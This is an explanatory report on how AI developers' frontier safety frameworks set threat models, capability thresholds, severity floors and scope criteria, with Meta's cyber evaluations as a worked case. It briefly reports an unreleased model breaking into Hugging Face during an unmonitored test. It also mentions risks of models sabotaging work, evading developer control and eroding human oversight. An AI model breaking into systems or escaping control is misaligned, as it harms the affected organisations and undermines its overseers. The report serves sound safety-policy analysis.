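# How frontier AI developers' safety frameworks articulate threat models

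## What a frontier safety framework is and what its threat models contain

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta with its Frontier AI Framework. These policies deal mainly with a few very large dangers, such as a model helping someone build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

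Most frameworks define levels of capability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Each of these capability thresholds is based on a threat model, an account of who or what could cause which harm with the model's help, and how. Without the threat model, an outsider cannot judge whether a developer has put the threshold in the right place.

### If a model can do X, then safeguard Y

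The frameworks began as conditional promises. A developer that starts training a model cannot be sure what the finished model will be able to do, and strong safeguards are expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds roughly 20% to the computing work it covers. The developer therefore commits in advance that if tests show a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place before the work goes further. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all four companies belong, argues that this "if-then" structure avoids both paying for safeguards too early and adding them too late.

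The developer first assesses whether the model has the dangerous ability, and so has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, the developer can still release the model or continue training it if it judges that the risk remaining with safeguards in place is low enough.

OpenAI's version has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI first applied the Critical level in 2026. On August 18, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might be Critical for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation, which made stronger safeguards compulsory. It reported that, with the right tools and access, the model could find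 unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The rule depends on measuring a model's capabilities accurately. Earlier that summer, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. No monitoring was running on the model, and Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Anthropic had a milder version of this problem. In February 2026 it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold for automating AI research, but Anthropic (2026) added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. Because it did not want to rely on that conclusion alone, it published a separate report on the risk that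 the model might sabotage its work. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy and introduced periodic Risk Reports, which set out threat models and evidence at length.

### The parts of a threat model

Threat modeling came to AI from cybersecurity and national security. Analysts try to anticipate how someone might use a system to do harm, then trace the steps that would lead to that harm. The Frontier Model Forum lists the usual methods: forecasting studies, expert surveys, workshops that bring AI researchers together with specialists in fields such as biosecurity, tabletop exercises, and studies of the history of comparable technologies. These methods produce threat scenarios, which describe specific courses of events in enough detail to identify the tasks an attacker would face and the model abilities that would help with them.

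A complete threat model has six parts, illustrated here with a hypothetical town council worried about a new AI tutor that teaches lock-picking.

| Part | Meaning | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who or what causes the harm | One of 200 residents who would burgle houses if they could get past a front-door lock |
| Baseline | What the actor can manage without the model | With library books and free videos, 2 in 100 learn to open the lock within a month |
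| Model's contribution | What the model adds | A patient tutor that corrects every attempt |
| Pathway | The steps from the model's ability to the harm | Learn the lock, find an empty house, get in and out, sell the goods |
| Outcome | The harm itself | Break-ins |
| Scale | How much of it counts as severe | 500 more break-ins a year than before |

Uplift is the difference between what an actor achieves with the model and what the same actor achieves at the baseline. In some threat models, the actor is the AI system itself, acting against the wishes of the people who run it.

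The council can now use the table to set a capability threshold. Suppose each successful burglar breaks into ten houses a year. At the baseline, 4 of the 200 residents succeed, which makes 40 break-ins. An additional 500 break-ins would take 50 more burglars, for a total of 54 out of 200, or 27 in 100. So the threshold is a tutor that can teach 27 out of 100 beginners to open an ordinary front-door lock within a month. The council can test this by giving the tutor to a group of volunteers and counting how many succeed.

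The threshold depends heavily on steps unrelated to locks. If only half of those who learn the skill find a buyer for stolen goods, the tutor has to train about twice as many people to do the same damage, and the threshold rises to 52 in 100. Someone who sees only the published threshold cannot tell which assumption about buyers produced it, or notice when that assumption goes out of date. Developers do change thresholds for this kind of reason. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern".

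The choice of baseline matters just as much. If better free videos appear and 15 in 100 residents can now learn without the tutor, a council that measures against the old baseline keeps its threshold at 27, while one that counts only what the tutor adds to the current situation raises it to 40. The Frontier Model Forum describes both approaches among developers and finds a fault in each. A fixed baseline doesn't account for changes in the world unrelated to the model, and it can handicap a careful developer whose competitors are less careful. A moving baseline allows what the report calls "risk creep". If three tutors are released in succession and each raises the success rate by 20 points, none reaches the 25-point increase that would alarm the council, yet the town ends up with 1,240 break-ins a year instead of 40.

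Developers judge their models against different baselines. As of mid-2025, Anthropic compared a model's abilities without safeguards with a fixed baseline from 2023, while Meta asked whether a model enabled something that existing tools, including other companies' frontier models, did not. OpenAI combines the two approaches. Its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, but it may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must publicly acknowledge the change.

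Real frameworks seldom contain arithmetic like the council's. Nuclear engineers can estimate failure rates from decades of records, but AI developers have no such records, and the numbers they do give often come from asking experts. Most thresholds are a sentence or two of prose, with words such as "significantly" or "meaningful" instead of a figure like the town's 27 in 100.

### Two ways of writing it down

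An outcome-led format starts with the harms to prevent, describes the scenarios that could lead to them, and then asks which abilities each scenario requires. Meta's 2025 framework follows this format. Its chemical and biological section, reprinted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), lists three outcomes with one or two threat scenarios under each. Meta then looks for enabling capabilities, the abilities a model would need to contribute to a scenario. Readers can trace each threshold back to a harm, but a dangerous ability that fits none of the listed outcomes has no obvious place in the document.

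A capability-led format lists dangerous abilities or risk categories and leaves most of the harm scenarios implicit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published thresholds in this format, with varying amounts of explanation. The barest example comes from G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. Its initial list has two entries, biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, each with the same short statement that strict measures become necessary once an AI could facilitate such threats. A list of abilities is easy to turn into tests and can catch routes to harm that nobody has written down, but outsiders have to guess which harms the developer is worried about.

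The two labels describe the published text, but developers may have reasoned in a different order. Google DeepMind says it first analyzes the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimal set of abilities a model would need to follow them. OpenAI keeps a threat model for every category it tracks, and an internal group reviews and approves each one. The Frontier Model Forum holds that good threat modeling usually works in both directions. Some developers also put the pathways in a different document. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, has a section on the specific pathways by which a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, could do harm in high-stakes settings.

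### How the practice spread

METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Governments took it up at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each agreeing to publish a policy of this kind. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies. California had by then passed SB 53, a law that requires large developers to publish a framework and describe their thresholds in it.

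The documents change often. Anthropic has issued nine versions, five of them in 2026.

| Developer | Version | Date | Main content or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version |
| Anthropic | 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | More flexible rules; six months between evaluations instead of three |
| Anthropic | 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programs; AI research threshold split in two |
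| Anthropic | 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Narrower security standard, without sophisticated insiders |
| Anthropic | 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite; Risk Reports and safety roadmaps |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer definition of the AI research threshold |
| Anthropic | 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Larger role for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in outside review of Risk Reports |
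| Anthropic | 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| Anthropic | 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Current version in December 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | December 18, 2023 | First version |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 15, 2025 | Three tracked categories with High and Critical thresholds |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 28, 2026 | Companion document for California and EU rules |
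| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 | May 17, 2024 | First version |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0 | February 4, 2025 | Second version |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 | September 22, 2025 | Thresholds for misuse, AI research and misalignment |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | Latest version listed in July 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Threat scenarios grouped under catastrophic outcomes |
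| Meta | Second framework | April 2026 | Update of the 2025 policy |

Google DeepMind's dates come from its *The Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and Anthropic's policy page (2026), last updated on December 2, still has version 3.4 at the top. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). When OpenAI (2026) added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation. The *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, whereas the *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control but none for self-improvement.

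In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. In late September OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was also working on a framework to codify its safety practices for training runs.

### What most frameworks share

METR compared the twelve policies of December 2025 and found nine common elements. Six of the policies, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, contain all nine elements. All twelve policies include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven include measures to protect the model's weights (the files needed to run it) from theft, and nine include capability thresholds. Only eight include conditions for halting development. Seven commit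 the developer to drawing out a model's full abilities in tests, which is a low count given how much an if-then rule depends on those tests.

METR names biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research as the three most common threat models. In its table of coverage, eleven of the twelve policies include biological weapons in some form, but only six include automated AI research or self-improvement. Autonomous replication, large-scale persuasion and deliberate deception by a model appear less often. The Frontier Model Forum sees a similar consensus forming among its members around three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and dangerous autonomous behavior, which includes both automated AI research and models that act against human intentions. Each member's framework covers at least two of these domains. All the members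 limit their frameworks to severe, large-scale harm, but they do not share a threshold for deaths or economic damage.

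## How developers decide which harms are in scope

Frontier safety frameworks cover only a small part of the harm AI can do. Anthropic, for example, addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. To be in scope, a harm must first meet a severity floor, the smallest scale of harm the framework covers. OpenAI and Meta also apply inclusion tests based on how the harm would come about and, in OpenAI's case, whether anyone could measure the risk in advance.

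### Severity floors

OpenAI's two frameworks set different minimum levels of harm. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI deliberately set this threshold high so that the largest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles smaller harms elsewhere in its safety work. The Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal requirements, covers any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, this second threshold is 40 times lower for deaths and 200 times lower for economic damage.

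The lower figures match those in California's SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, gives the full definition as death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. A California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier draft gives the number as more than 100 people, so legislators halved it before the bill passed. OpenAI's wording is slightly narrower than the law's. An attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's figure of 50 deaths.

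Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, to mean the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and gives no numerical threshold. Anthropic leaves statutory figures such as California's to separate compliance documents. The closest the policy comes to a measure of severity is its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which in that version concerned damage far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

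The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) concern "severe" harm, and a lower set, added in April 2026, concerns harm that is "significant" but not severe. The framework's glossary defines neither word. The lack of definitions matters a good deal for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A member of GovAI, an AI governance research group, points out in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) that the upper and lower thresholds for those weapons differ only in which of the two words they use. Meta doesn't give a figure for how much harm counts either. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the April 2026 version of its policy, defines an outcome as catastrophic if its effects are large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.

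Suppose a model gives an extremist group expert help with a chemical weapon, and the resulting attack kills 60 people but does little property damage. In a second case, the same kind of attack kills 5,000 people.

| Definition | 60 deaths | 5,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Below the floor | Severe |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Covered | Covered |
| California, SB 53 | Covered | Covered |
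| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Almost certainly below | Unclear; far short of an existential threat |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Unclear; perhaps "significant" | Probably "severe" |
| Meta, April 2026 | Unclear | Probably catastrophic |

In practice, the floors differ less than it appears in the table, because frameworks consider the harm a model could lead to, not only the harm that has occurred. A model that helped kill 60 people with a chemical weapon could perhaps have helped kill thousands, in which case OpenAI's higher floor would cover it too. The floors differ most for harms that are inherently limited in scale, such as an attack on a single hospital's computers.

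California's "single incident" condition also excludes losses spread across many separate incidents. If AI-run scams took $200,000 each from 10,000 people over a year, the total would be $2 billion, twice California's threshold, but the law probably wouldn't cover it because each theft is a separate incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no single-incident condition, but $2 billion is only 1% of $200 billion, the low end of its threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. Meta lists scaled fraud and extortion among its catastrophic outcomes, provided the financial loss is "significant".

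### The inclusion tests

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. Meta has four, and OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's 2025 framework partly inspired its own list.

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal pathway from frontier AI to the harm. Meta also wants at least one threat scenario along that pathway that it can simulate.
- Severe, or in Meta's version catastrophic: this is the severity floor again.
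- Net new: nobody can currently bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of actor or at that cost, without advanced AI. OpenAI suggests the tools available in 2021 as the comparison.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.
- Measurable (OpenAI only): OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm.

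The third test, whether a harm is net new, takes cost into account, so almost any harm that AI makes much cheaper to cause will pass it. The timing and measurement tests exclude more harms.

Developers may keep a harm under consideration without adding it to their main categories. OpenAI has "Research Categories" for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet its criteria, and Meta has a section on "emerging" outcomes. Neither has thresholds like those for the main categories, although a capability in OpenAI's Research Categories can lead to extra safeguards.

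#### Persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons and hacking, but the 2025 version dropped it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns persuasion to the Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave), to limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and to investigations of misuse. OpenAI also argued that many of the difficulties need society-wide solutions, such as standards for labeling where content came from.

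The company stated that persuasion risks do not fit its criteria, but it did not say which criterion they fail. Plausibility is probably not the obstacle, since mass propaganda could lead to communal violence with thousands of deaths, although only through the choices of a great many people. Persuasion also seems to meet the "net new" criterion on cost, since a government could run an influence campaign in 2021 but had to pay people to write it.

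Harm from persuasion is harder to measure, because a study can show that a model changes people's opinions but not what those people will then do. Timing also weakens the case for including persuasion, because opinions usually shift over weeks or months, which gives opponents, journalists and courts time to respond. An election swung by a deceptive campaign is an exception, because a country cannot easily rerun it.

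Difficulty of measurement can't fully explain why OpenAI excluded persuasion. OpenAI created its research list partly for capabilities that it cannot yet measure rigorously, and it left persuasion off that list too. Its explanation refers to its definition of severe harm, so OpenAI seems to doubt that harm from persuasion is severe enough to meet that definition.

#### Nuclear weapons

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to its research list in 2025, although the harm nuclear weapons can cause is clearly severe. The expertise needed to make a working weapon is classified, and a builder also needs fissile material and specialized equipment. OpenAI concluded that it could not fully study the subject outside a classified setting, so it cannot build the tests its criteria require.

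Meta puts the same risks on its "emerging" list for a somewhat different reason. It regards access to materials as the main bottleneck, which expert information from a model would not remove. Meta's reason would weaken if nuclear material became easier to get, and OpenAI's would weaken if governments gave it a way to run classified tests.

#### Slow and cumulative harms

Meta describes a case in which people gradually lose the ability to oversee AI. An organization builds AI into its operations and lets AI systems do more of the supervising, and its staff lose the skills they would need to step in. The scenario is plausible and new, and it could end very badly. But the harm would build slowly, and for a long time the organization could reverse it by retraining people. Meta lists the scenario as emerging and sets no threshold for it.

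Meta acknowledges that its scope criteria exclude some catastrophic harms because they "may unfold gradually or be partially remediable". It calls these harms serious and leaves them to other safety processes.

Some slow harms meet the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion because they only need to be irremediable. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, which could take months, because a rapid and hard-to-follow rise in AI capabilities might be impossible to undo. Meta also doesn't apply the timing test very strictly. Its list includes "pig butchering" scams, in which a fraudster spends weeks or months winning a victim's trust before taking the money. Victims can sometimes recover part of their losses, and the total builds up one person at a time.

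### How the law changed the lists

Developers chose these filters themselves, but since 2025 legislators have also defined which harms a framework must cover. In SB 53, the size of the harm is only half of the definition. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
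- evading the control of its developer or user.

California's law excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. The second item on its list also seems to exclude a criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, because a human is supervising. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all cover that case in their frameworks. Manipulation is not on California's list. From 2027, the state must review several of the law's definitions every year, including "frontier model" but not "catastrophic risk".

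The European Union took a broader approach. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU AI Act, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part that covers the most advanced models. The chapter sets no numerical minimum for harm. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offense; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The chapter's examples include public mental health, the environment, democratic processes and concentration of power.

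Under the Code, speed and irreversibility are "contributing characteristics", which help to identify a systemic risk but are not required. Meta and OpenAI require a harm to be either fast or irreversible.

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behavior or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at decision-makers in high-stakes positions. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, April 2025) reported that some members of the European Parliament were unhappy with the latest draft, which had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. But in the final text, manipulation is one of the four risks that developers must always assess.

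Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind announced a threshold for harmful manipulation. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented the threshold as an outgrowth of the company's own research. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in certain high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind still labels the threshold exploratory. It acknowledges that the harm would develop more slowly than other harms and that society could defend itself, but treats these points as reasons to avoid very costly security measures rather than to exclude the risk.

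In May 2026, OpenAI again included manipulation in its published policies because of the EU Code, this time in its Frontier Governance Framework. The framework's entry on manipulation covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

So far, manipulation's return to scope has had little practical content. OpenAI describes three capability tiers each for cyber offense, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It also argues that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing beforehand. The Code directs developers to define measurable tiers for each of the four risks. The tiers may exist in the fuller framework that OpenAI's public document summarizes, but outsiders cannot tell what level of manipulative ability would make OpenAI hold back a model.

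Similarly, nuclear risk falls under one of OpenAI's legal headings, but the top two tiers under that heading describe only biological and chemical threats.

| Policy or law | Manipulation | Nuclear and radiological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Dropped in 2025 | On the research list |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | In scope, with no tiers | In scope, with no tiers of their own |
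| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Exploratory threshold | Share a threshold with chemical and biological weapons |
| Meta, April 2026 | Absent, apart from fraud and scams | On the "emerging" list |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | No threshold | No threshold |
| California, SB 53 | Absent | In scope |
| EU Code of Practice | In scope | In scope |

Google DeepMind's shared threshold covers help to attackers in "reference scenarios". The framework does not list these scenarios, so readers cannot tell whether any of them is nuclear. Anthropic's weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, though Anthropic elsewhere mentions weapons development as one of the fields in which automated research could upset the balance of power.

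### The argument over narrow scope

The main reason to keep the list short is that an if-then rule needs a threshold that can be tested. If no test can detect when a model crosses the threshold, the developer has to decide by impression, and commercial pressure will tend to push it toward deciding that the model has not. Meta gives a similar reason for its criteria, which are meant to make the framework workable and let the company base its decisions on evidence. A short list also keeps specialists and safeguards focused on the dangers that could kill the most people.

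Persuasion shows how hard it can be to decide whether a harm is in scope. An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service. The researcher considered it hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Persuasion can also be beneficial. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories they believed, and a test that measured only persuasive power would not distinguish this from propaganda.

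Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution and other policy institutes, argued that OpenAI's decision ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that fights AI-manipulated content, called the decision a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought it would be troubling if companies gave certain risks lower priority just as their models were approaching them.

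Bogen's concern applies especially to the measurability test. A harm stays off the main list until someone builds a good test for it. Developers build many of these tests, and they have less reason to work on a harm that is off the list. OpenAI partly addresses this by committing to develop threat models and tests for everything in its research categories, but it makes no such commitment for persuasion.

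The claim that persuasion is too hard to measure has also become weaker. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), Google DeepMind has developed a new suite of manipulation evaluations that includes human participants. Experiments like these measure whether people change their minds, not the harm that follows, but biological tests have the same limitation. OpenAI's biological tests measure whether a model can supply and apply dangerous knowledge, and the company has to infer the casualties. Inferring harm takes fewer steps for a weapon than for a change of opinion, which is a fair reason to treat a manipulation threshold as provisional but a weaker reason to have none.

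OpenAI's preferred alternative, monitoring after release, makes sense for a model that runs on the company's own servers, where staff can spot a coordinated campaign and close the accounts behind it. It is much less effective for a model whose weights anyone can download.

Monitoring is even less useful for slow harms. A developer can search its records for an influence operation, but it could not tell from any single account or conversation that people across an economy were losing the ability to supervise the systems they depend on. Of the policies and laws compared here, only the EU Code directs developers to look for risks this broad and allows a slow, reversible risk to be in scope.

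## Meta's format: starting from catastrophic outcomes

Meta's framework lists a harm as a catastrophic outcome if it meets Meta's inclusion criteria. Meta then works backward from each outcome to the threat scenarios that could lead to it and the capabilities that would enable them. It tests its model for those capabilities and uses the results to assign the model to one of three risk thresholds: "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical".

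Threat modeling typically begins with the most severe potential outcomes, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Meta argues for building its framework in that order mainly because outcomes change less than capabilities. A company held to ransom faces the same harm whether the attackers used a model from 2024 or one from 2026, though the two models have very different capabilities. In the first version of the framework, Meta (2025) gave two more arguments. The first is that advanced capabilities can do good as well as harm, so a developer that looks only at capabilities will overstate the danger of some models. For example, a model that finds security flaws can help people repair software as well as attack it. The second is that starting from outcomes lets the developer set aside risks that a capability might create only in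 theory.

### From outcome to test result

The first of Meta's three cyber outcomes, Cyber 1, shows how the chain works in version 2, published on April 7, 2026.

| Step | Cyber 1 |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic outcome | AI makes it much easier or cheaper to carry out a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| Threat scenario (TS.1.1) | A model contributes substantially to a break-in at an organization whose security is typical of its kind. The attackers might demand a ransom or steal the company's most valuable secrets, for much less money or time than they would need without frontier AI |
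| Enabling capabilities | Running a whole intrusion without detection; writing personalized phishing messages on a massive scale; creating malware that common defenses miss; mapping complex networks much faster than a professional |
| First test | Simple security challenges |
| Second test | Realistic attacks on practice networks |
| Risk threshold | "Moderate or lower" or "high", depending on the tests |

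The capabilities are only examples, since Meta does not publish its scenarios in full.

The first test uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a flaw in a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. A challenge counts as simple if it has one target, minimal defenses and only a few steps. Meta gives the model no hints and measures how likely it is to solve each challenge at least once in ten attempts. If the model scores below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" for cyber and does not run the second test. If the model reaches 75% in any category, it goes on to the second test. Until that test is complete, Meta treats the model as "high" and does not deploy it.

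Allowing ten attempts makes the first test very sensitive. If a model has a 13% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, it would fail all ten attempts about 25% of the time (0.87^10), so it would score about 75% and go through to the next stage. Meta intends these early tests to establish that a risk is absent, and a low score is good evidence of that. A high score is only a reason to examine the model more closely.

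In the second test, the model attacks a network of several machines with standard defenses. It must break in, gain more access, move between machines and reach a goal. Meta's example of a "high" result is a model that completes at least one such challenge within ten attempts without setting off an alert. Meta also tests whether the model can automate any single step that currently limits attackers.

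The rating applies to a particular way of releasing the model. If Meta plans to publish the weights, it also tests the model after further training, because anyone who downloads the model could train it further. A model rated "moderate or lower" as a chat service could therefore be rated "high" if its weights were published.

The other two cyber outcomes follow the same pattern:

- **Cyber 2:** AI finds and reliably exploits unknown critical flaws in popular software, with casualties or losses on the same scale. The scenario concerns flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. A model counts as "high" if Meta obtains working proof that it can exploit a critical flaw in widely used code.
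- **Cyber 3:** AI allows criminals to run fraud, extortion and scams on a much larger scale. Meta gives no fixed score for this outcome. It first works out which parts of a scam operation are the bottlenecks, then tests whether the model removes them.

### How Meta used the scenarios in 2026

In April 2026, Meta applied version 2 to Muse Spark, the language model behind its Meta AI assistant. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the model scored 79.0% within ten attempts on Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level challenges. This score triggered the second stage, where the model completed none of ten attack scenarios involving several machines. Irregular, the security company that built the scenarios, ran them independently. Its *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model could scout a network and sometimes get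 in, but could not yet combine the steps into a complete attack. Meta rated the cyber risk as moderate, and Irregular considered its results consistent with that assessment.

Muse Spark did much better on isolated tasks, solving 19 of 27 at least once in 20 attempts. Meta acknowledges that a model that reliably handles single phases of an attack may help attackers who can manage the rest themselves. Yet it based the rating largely on the model's failure to link the phases, and asked whether the model could "meaningfully automate" the scenarios. A model can contribute a good deal to an attack without automating it. The rating may still be right, since one success in 20 attempts is hardly reliable, but Meta came closer to judging whether the model could carry out a whole attack than to applying the standard in its framework.

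Meta's definitions had also shifted. Cyber 1 in the framework covers attacks that injure or kill people or cost a lot of money. The report defines it as AI systems that can carry out multi-stage attacks on their own, with no mention of casualties or losses.

Meta made the fullest use of a scenario for Cyber 3. It hired an outside company, Charlemagne Labs, to analyze the costs and practical requirements of the main kinds of scam. Charlemagne Labs found that AI could help scammers most in tasks other than talking to the victim, such as hacking and gathering information about targets. Meta then tested how well Muse Spark could deceive a skeptical simulated victim. The model scored 57.3 out of 100, slightly above the best of four open models at 54.0. Based on the scam analysis, Meta concluded that such a small gain would not produce the jump in scale that Cyber 3 describes. Meta could have flagged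 the high score using only a list of dangerous abilities, but it needed the scenario to judge how little the score mattered.

By July, scores on the first test were so close to the maximum that it could measure little further improvement. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives the newer model's Cybench score as 97.0% within ten attempts. In the second stage, Muse Spark 1.1 completed one of the ten attack scenarios, once in 20 attempts. That result is borderline for Meta's example of "high", because a random selection of ten of the 20 attempts would include the successful one half the time. Meta does not say whether the successful attempt set off an alert.

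The evidence for Cyber 2 was also mixed. The model reproduced 59.0% of the known flaws in a large collection of real open-source software, up from 43.5% for its predecessor. But it turned known flaws into working attacks in only 5 of 869 cases, with two hours for each, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 216. Meta does not say which result decided the rating. It concluded that it could not rule out "high" for cyber, treated the model as high-risk and added safeguards. It then judged the remaining risk to be "moderate or lower" and released the model to outside developers. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* gives the same final rating to a variant of the April model.

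These results may not describe Meta's models for long. Both Muse Spark models struggled to sustain progress across many steps in the attack scenarios. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), an October announcement, introduced a more capable series that the company had trained on long-running tasks to help it sustain progress.

### Cyber 1 before and after

The first version of the framework, from February 2025, had three outcomes for cyber and three for chemical and biological weapons. Version 2 revises those six and adds two for loss of control. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described the new version as "significantly updated and more rigorous". The changes to Cyber 1 are among the largest.

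| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "Automated end-to-end compromise of a best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment" | AI "substantially lowers the barrier or reduces cost" of a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| Target's security | Fully patched, with state-of-the-art protection | Typical for that kind of organization |
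| Model's role | Automates the whole attack | Contributes substantially |
| Comparison | Much cheaper than black-market services, or fast | Much cheaper or faster than without frontier AI |
| Harm required | None beyond the break-in | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| Example capability | Solving complex capture-the-flag challenges like a professional | The four abilities listed earlier |

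The new version covers many more attacks. Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a group of hospitals running outdated software, and people die because doctors cannot reach patient records. The 2025 wording would exclude this attack because the hospitals' security fell well short of best practice. It would also exclude the attack if a person had to guide the model through some of the steps. The 2026 wording has neither exclusion.

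The new outcome is narrower in one respect. In 2025 the model only had to break into a well-defended company, but now the attack also has to cause serious harm.

### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

Version 2 also changed how much a model must contribute to a scenario. In 2025, Meta reserved the critical threshold for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that model. In 2026, Meta made "substantially contribute" its main standard, which a model meets if it is "a material factor" in the outcome.

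A ransomware gang might already be able to attack a large company by hiring eight specialists for six months. If a new model lets two people do it in three weeks, the model is clearly a material factor in the attack, but it does not uniquely enable it, since the gang could have done it anyway.

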